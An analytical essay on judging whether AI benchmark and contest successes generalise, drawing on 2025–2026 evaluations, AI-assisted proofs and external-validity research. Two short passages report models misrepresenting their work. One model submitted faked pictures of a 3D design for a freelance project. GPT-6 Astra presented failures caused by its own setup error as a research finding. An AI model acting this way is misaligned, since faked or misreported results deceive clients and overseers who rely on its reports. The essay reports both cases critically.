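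Even within one domain, a model can do much better on some tasks than on others of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing each two-hour task.

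### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most benchmarks get harder as models improve, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Researchers at Google tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 of these questions, which come in families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

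The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, making 16 correct answers in a row. If a model is right c times out of six on one question, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / 360.

A variant answered correctly in five of six tries scores one third. A family's score is the product of its four variants' scores, so one wrong answer in 24 tries cuts it from 100% to 33%. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92%. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two leaders on Epoch AI's index, came ninth with 74%.

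Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions and directions, miscounted objects, and had trouble when one object partly hid another. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with symbolic ones. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had more time to reason, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Another 8% of errors came from answering a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, such as giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle.

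Across 19 types of question, models tended to be less accurate where people were more accurate (correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. This fits Mitchell's warning that people misjudge the distance between tasks.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so it is better evidence of where models fail. The human standard was also lower than the title suggests. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, which is below the best models, and nobody tested whether people could get 16 in a row. General models now make most of their elementary mistakes on pictures, the subject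 of deep learning's most famous early win.

### The proofs of 2026

The nearest counterpart to the contest wins of 2012 came in mathematics in 2026. In September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. It shows that a flow that starts out smooth doesn't always stay smooth, because speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. This settles one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that this can happen with no outside force at all, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

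In the same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood series. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Kelly and colleagues cite a version by Alpöge for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. This version also covers the generalised hypothesis, which concerns a family of similar functions.

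These results are stronger evidence of ability than AlexNet's win was. AlexNet's score depended on the choice of photographs, and a model can do well on a benchmark because it has seen similar questions. There was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, and a proof that passes the checker is correct no matter who checks it. The results also refute the idea that such models can only repeat what people have written.

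Success at finding proofs is weaker evidence of breadth because a checker can discard failed attempts, so only one attempt at each step has to work. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time if all of them ran throughout. If each attempt at a step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed. By contrast, a 16-step job in which the model gets each step right 98% of the time goes wrong more than a quarter of the time if nobody checks the steps.

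Automatic checking also helps in training. The reinforcement learning that Huan and colleagues used needs a way to decide which answers to reward, and in mathematics a computer can easily do this millions of times. The proofs are therefore a good reason to expect rapid progress wherever a program can check answers, as it can in much of software and some of chip design. AlphaGo's methods carried over to the same kinds of problem. For work that only a person can judge, the best evidence comes from measuring that work directly.

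### Office work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

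A score of 65% was still a failure, because an editor would have sent back the work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch AI's house style. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the standard. But Epoch AI had already dropped basic chart-making from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try and the staff had begun to leave it to the model.

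Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample. The broader Remote Labor Index covers 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A project typically took a person 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press.

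Part of that sixfold rise came from a better setup around the model. In the later test, a second copy of the model criticised the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and the leading model had a budget of up to $150 per project. This kind of review is a poor substitute for the checker that mathematics has. When the organisers tried using AI for the final grading, it overrated one model's success almost threefold. One model had submitted faked pictures of a 3D design, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the design itself. The index also gives little support for using METR's measure outside software, because projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for the models.

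ORGWorld tests models on simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the other 16 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Fable 5.2 led this test of sustained work but had come ninth on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, so its rank on either test would have been a poor guide to its rank on the other.

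These tests use different standards, so their percentages can't be compared. They all show that models that are close to perfect on hard mathematics still fail at much paid work, though these failures are quickly becoming less common. Success with proofs was a reasonable sign that models would improve at office work, but a poor guide to how well they could do it.

### Laboratory science

Direct measurements are scarcer for laboratory science. GDPx includes biology and materials science, but its 206 tasks cover 11 domains, or about 19 per domain if evenly spread. That is too few to estimate performance precisely in any one science, and tasks done on a computer leave out bench work.

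One of Epoch AI's tasks was closer to what an experimental scientist does. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

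A proof checker would have rejected a comparable error in mathematics within seconds. In a laboratory, a researcher might discover it only by repeating the experiment, which can take weeks and use up scarce material. A model could still be very useful in the lab for analysing data or writing code, since a scientist can test both on a computer. But success in mathematics gives little reason to assume that a model can decide what to measure or notice when the equipment, rather than the cell, caused a surprising result.

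## How to judge a claim that success will carry over

People outside AI have long faced the same problem. A school board has to decide whether an idea that succeeded in an experiment in another state will work in its own classrooms, and a doctor has to decide whether the results of a drug trial in one city apply to patients in another. Philosophers and statisticians study this problem under the name "external validity", and much of what they have worked out also applies to a method that wins a benchmark.

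### Small classes in Tennessee and California

Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, but the same policy failed in California. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) explains that California introduced it quickly and on a large scale. The state needed many more teachers, so it hired less experienced ones, and schools took rooms away from other activities that had also helped children learn. Small classes work only alongside what Hardie and Cartwright call helping factors, here good teachers and enough space. California lacked these, and no experiment in Tennessee could have shown that, however well it was run.

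*Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) sets two conditions for success to carry over. What worked in the first setting must be able to play the same causal role in the second, and everything else it needs must be present there too. Cartwright and Stegenga (2011), in *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, give the example of an industrial magnet. Centuries of evidence show that magnets lift iron, but you would still check what is in a pile of rubbish before renting a magnet to clear it. AlexNet's success depended partly on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and a hospital with 300 scans has nothing comparable.

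Finding the right causal role often means describing the first success in more general terms. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave poor mothers food or money and taught them about nutrition, and their children became better nourished. The same programme achieved nothing in Bangladesh, where the mother-in-law ran the household and had not attended the lessons. The right lesson to take from Tamil Nadu would have been to help whoever runs the household, rather than the mother specifically.

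A description of what neural networks do well can help predict where else they will work, but only if it is neither too specific nor too general. "Convolutional networks recognise photographs" is too specific to help a protein chemist. "Convolutional networks find patterns that recur across a grid" is useful, and Jinbo Xu's group relied on something like it when they treated pairs of amino acids as pixels in an image. "Deep learning finds patterns in data" is too general, because it fits every domain and so can't help anyone judge which ones are promising.

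### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers usually list threats, or what might go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere, and rarely state the assumptions that would make it safe to apply. Listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim set out to state those assumptions formally.

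In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and officials in New York, where people are older, want to know what it would do there. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, then

effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age).

Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among people under 50 and by 30 points among people 50 and older. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the average effect there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. If only half of New Yorkers are under 50, the average effect there is 20 points.

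Suppose the researchers had recorded people's language skills instead of their ages, and that these also differ between the cities. The Los Angeles figure applies unchanged if the skills differ only because New Yorkers learn the language younger, but it needs adjusting if they differ because the cities' ages do. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so officials can choose correctly only if they know why the skills differ. If every mechanism might differ between the cities, nothing learned in Los Angeles applies to New York.

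For deep learning, the treatment is replacing the old method with a network, and the effect is the drop in error. A hospital could take a network's results on clear and blurred X-rays from another hospital and weight them by how common each kind is among its own X-rays. This would work only if the network processes blurred X-rays the same way at both hospitals. The pneumonia networks that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from show how that assumption can fail.

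### Checking the first result

Some claims fail before the question of carrying over arises, because the first success was smaller than it looked or was a success at something else. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that ImageNet lacks construct validity as a test of vision in general, and that GLUE lacks it as a test of language understanding. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals from colleagues and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats, without using a theory of what understanding a language requires. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and only around 1% each from China and India.

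Raji and colleagues object to claims like Microsoft's in January 2021 that a model's score on GLUE's successor was an important milestone toward general AI. They don't object to benchmarks for well-defined tasks, such as transcribing speech. A reader can often correct a claim like Microsoft's by replacing the benchmark's name with a description of its questions.

Data leakage can make even a well-chosen test worthless. It occurs when a model trains on information it would not have in real use, often about the test cases. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes eight types. In one study, a model for predicting high blood pressure used data on whether patients were taking drugs for it. In another, images from the same patient appeared in both the training and test data, although the researchers made a claim about new patients.

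Kapoor and Narayanan also reran the studies that had found complex methods, such as random forests, far better than logistic regression at predicting civil wars. Every study contained leakage, and after correction the complex methods were not substantially better than logistic regression, which is decades old. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers. In the survey's journal version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These figures are not an error rate, because they come from reviews meant to find mistakes. Contests are better protected because an outside organiser usually withholds the test answers until the end.

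### How much one win should count

A simple calculation shows why it matters how a success came to be reported. Suppose a new method is either general, meaning that it works in 70% of domains, or narrow, meaning that it works in 20%, and that the two are equally likely. Before any test, its chance of working in a given domain is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

Now someone picks a domain in advance, tries the method there, and it works. Out of 100 such methods, 50 would be general and 35 of those would pass, while 50 would be narrow and 10 of those would pass. So 35 of the 45 that pass are general, or 78%. The chance of success in the next domain is then

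0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.59.

Suppose instead that the developers tried ten domains and reported only a success. The probability of failing in all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or practically zero, for a general method and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, for a narrow one. Nearly all of the 50 general methods and about 45 of the 50 narrow ones would therefore have a success to report. The method has only a 53% chance of being general, and its chance of succeeding in a new domain is 46%, hardly better than before the announcement.

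| Evidence | Chance the method is general | Chance in a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| One win, in a domain chosen in advance | 78% | 59% |
| A win from ten tries, other results hidden | 53% | 46% |
| One win and nine failures, all reported | under 0.1% | 20% |
| Three wins from three tries | 98% | 69% |
| Three wins from thirty tries, other results hidden | 51% | 46% |

Nobody knows how many attempts it took to get deep learning's early wins in speech, photographs and molecules. The last two rows quantify the doubt this creates about those wins.

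The percentages depend on invented starting figures. Someone who thought only one method in ten was general would raise the chance of success in the next domain from 25% to 34% after a win in a domain chosen in advance. The calculation also assumes that the method stays the same, that the next domain has not already been tried, and that results in different domains are independent once we know whether the method is general or narrow. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If three domains were so alike that a method always succeeded or failed in all three, three wins would count as one, and the chance would be 59% instead of 69%. For the same reason, a win on photographs should raise hopes for X-rays more than for loan applications.

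A small trial in the new domain can matter more than the whole earlier record. Suppose a method that suits the domain passes the trial 90% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 10% of the time. A pass raises the 59% to 93% and the 46% to 89%, so it hardly matters any more whether the developers hid their failures.

### Six questions to ask

1. Who chose the test, and who held the answers? The best case is an outside organiser who picked the task before seeing any results.
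2. How strong was the baseline? It should be the method specialists would use, with the same data and as much tuning.
3. How many attempts went unreported? Developers should be able to list every domain they tried and every contest they lost.
4. What made the method work? The most useful evidence is an ablation test, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure the loss. Grosse thought results without a causal explanation were unlikely to generalise.
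5. Does the new domain have the same conditions? Hardie and Cartwright suggest a premortem, which means imagining that the project has failed and asking how.
6. What would a cheap direct trial show? A developer can hold back the newest cases, run the old and new methods on them, and decide beforehand what result would count. If the two were equally good, the new one would win at least 15 of 20 independent comparisons only about 2% of the time.

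Researchers who publish results of this kind can use *REFORMS*, a longer checklist on which 19 specialists agreed.

### The Merck win, as it looked in November 2012

The choice of test was the strongest part of the evidence. Merck picked the 15 datasets and Kaggle ran the contest, so the winners could select a task that suited them only by choosing whether to enter. Markoff reports that they decided to enter at the last minute. Kaggle's Anthony Goldbloom told him that nobody would have expected deep learning to win on such data, and Markoff noted that neural networks usually did well only with much larger datasets.

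The opposition was good too. Meek, in *First Boehringer and now Merck ‘gamifies’ clinical research*, a trade report of 5 November, noted that the second-placed team included two winners of another drug company's earlier contest. All the contestants had the same training data and the same description of each molecule, as Dahl and colleagues later stressed, so better data can't explain the win. But neither Meek nor Markoff gave the winning margin, so readers couldn't tell whether the win was a breakthrough or a narrow lead. The printed *New York Times* also reported that the contest involved 15 molecules, and on 29 November corrected this to 15 files with thousands of molecules in each.

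Goldbloom's remark that deep learning had won for the first time should also have raised a doubt, since people may have tried it in earlier Kaggle contests and lost, and nobody said how often that had happened.

The cause of the win was also unclear. Meek reported that the team had done no feature engineering, which means designing useful inputs by hand. Neither he nor Markoff mentioned that the entry combined neural networks with other methods. A month later, the abstract of *Dropout*, a talk at the NIPS conference, credited dropout with records in both object recognition and molecular activity. That was a useful clue, because one technique had helped in two very different domains.

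Other drug companies also had thousands of molecules with a measured value for each, which seemed to be what the method needed. Any of them could have tested it by withholding its latest measurements and predicting them. So in November 2012 it was reasonable to expect deep learning to do well on other companies' molecules, and to spend a few weeks testing it. The contest gave much less reason to expect it to predict which drugs would help patients, since that depends on many things a molecule's structure doesn't reveal. *Deep Learning 2012*, a blog's review of the year, was about as cautious, calling the technique worth investigating for real applications with significant data.

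Merck later found that networks usually beat random forests on 15 more of its own datasets, which fits the first expectation but doesn't test it on another company's molecules. A reader who saw the win as a success with tables of numbers in general would have been wrong for over a decade, because tree-based methods led on most business tables until 2025. Merck's tables had thousands of columns that all counted similar chemical features, while a bank's table might have 20 unrelated columns. Few people in 2012 could have known how much this difference would matter.

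### CellGemma, as it looks in December 2026

Suppose a drug company wants to use CellGemma to predict how a cell type missing from the model's training data will respond to drugs and gene changes.

The test is weaker than Merck's because the model's developers ran it themselves. One part used stem cells that the Arc Institute had chosen for its 2025 contest, and the gain there was small. The baselines included the average response but not the sum of two genes' separate effects. Results on 32 tests are less likely to be due to luck than a single win, but the company should still ask whether there were other tests.

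The two likely explanations for the improvement are the amount of training data and CellGemma's method of predicting only how a response differs from the average. If the data matter most, CellGemma should do best on cells that resemble those it was trained on. If the method matters most, smaller models could use the same method, and the company might not need CellGemma. An ablation test would separate the two effects.

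The company could also test CellGemma directly by altering 100 genes in its own cells and keeping the results away from the model. It could then check whether CellGemma predicts those results better than the average response does, and better than the experimental results from the most similar cell line do. For pairs of genes, it should also compare the model with the sum of the separate effects. On present evidence, CellGemma will probably beat the average response by a modest amount in a familiar kind of cell. Its chances are closer to even in unfamiliar cells, and there is too little evidence to say for pairs of genes.

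### Where the procedure fails

Past failures mislead when a method is improving quickly. Ma and colleagues recount that chemists used neural networks widely in the 1990s, then replaced them with support vector machines and random forests in the early 2000s. In the calculation above, one failure in a domain chosen in advance lowers the chance of success in the next from 45% to 34%, and a second lowers it to 26%. Someone who applied that calculation in 2011 would have counted the chemists' experience against deep learning. But the networks of 2012 were hardly the same method as those of 1995, because researchers had largely overcome the old limits on inputs and the tendency to overfit.

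It therefore helps to ask why an earlier attempt failed and whether the reason still applies. Promoters of a technology can always say that the new version is different, so they should be able to name what changed and show that it removes the old obstacle.

The questions can also make a reader too cautious. No two domains are identical, so anyone who wants to reject a claim can find a difference. The senior researchers who doubted AlexNet in Florence had plausible objections, and they were wrong. Asking how a difference would change the result, and by how much, is harder than noticing it but much more informative.

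Outsiders often can't check general models for leakage, because developers seldom publish all their training data. Orr and Kang report that one dataset commonly used to train language models contained examples from GLUE's tests. A company can avoid this problem by testing a model on records it has never put online, but people who only read published scores don't have that option.

A short trial can miss the cases that matter most. AI weather models beat the physical model on most ordinary measures but did worse on record heat, cold and wind, which a trial of a few weeks would probably not have included. When errors in rare cases do the most harm, a user needs to test the new method on past examples of those cases, or keep the old method running alongside it until enough of them have occurred.
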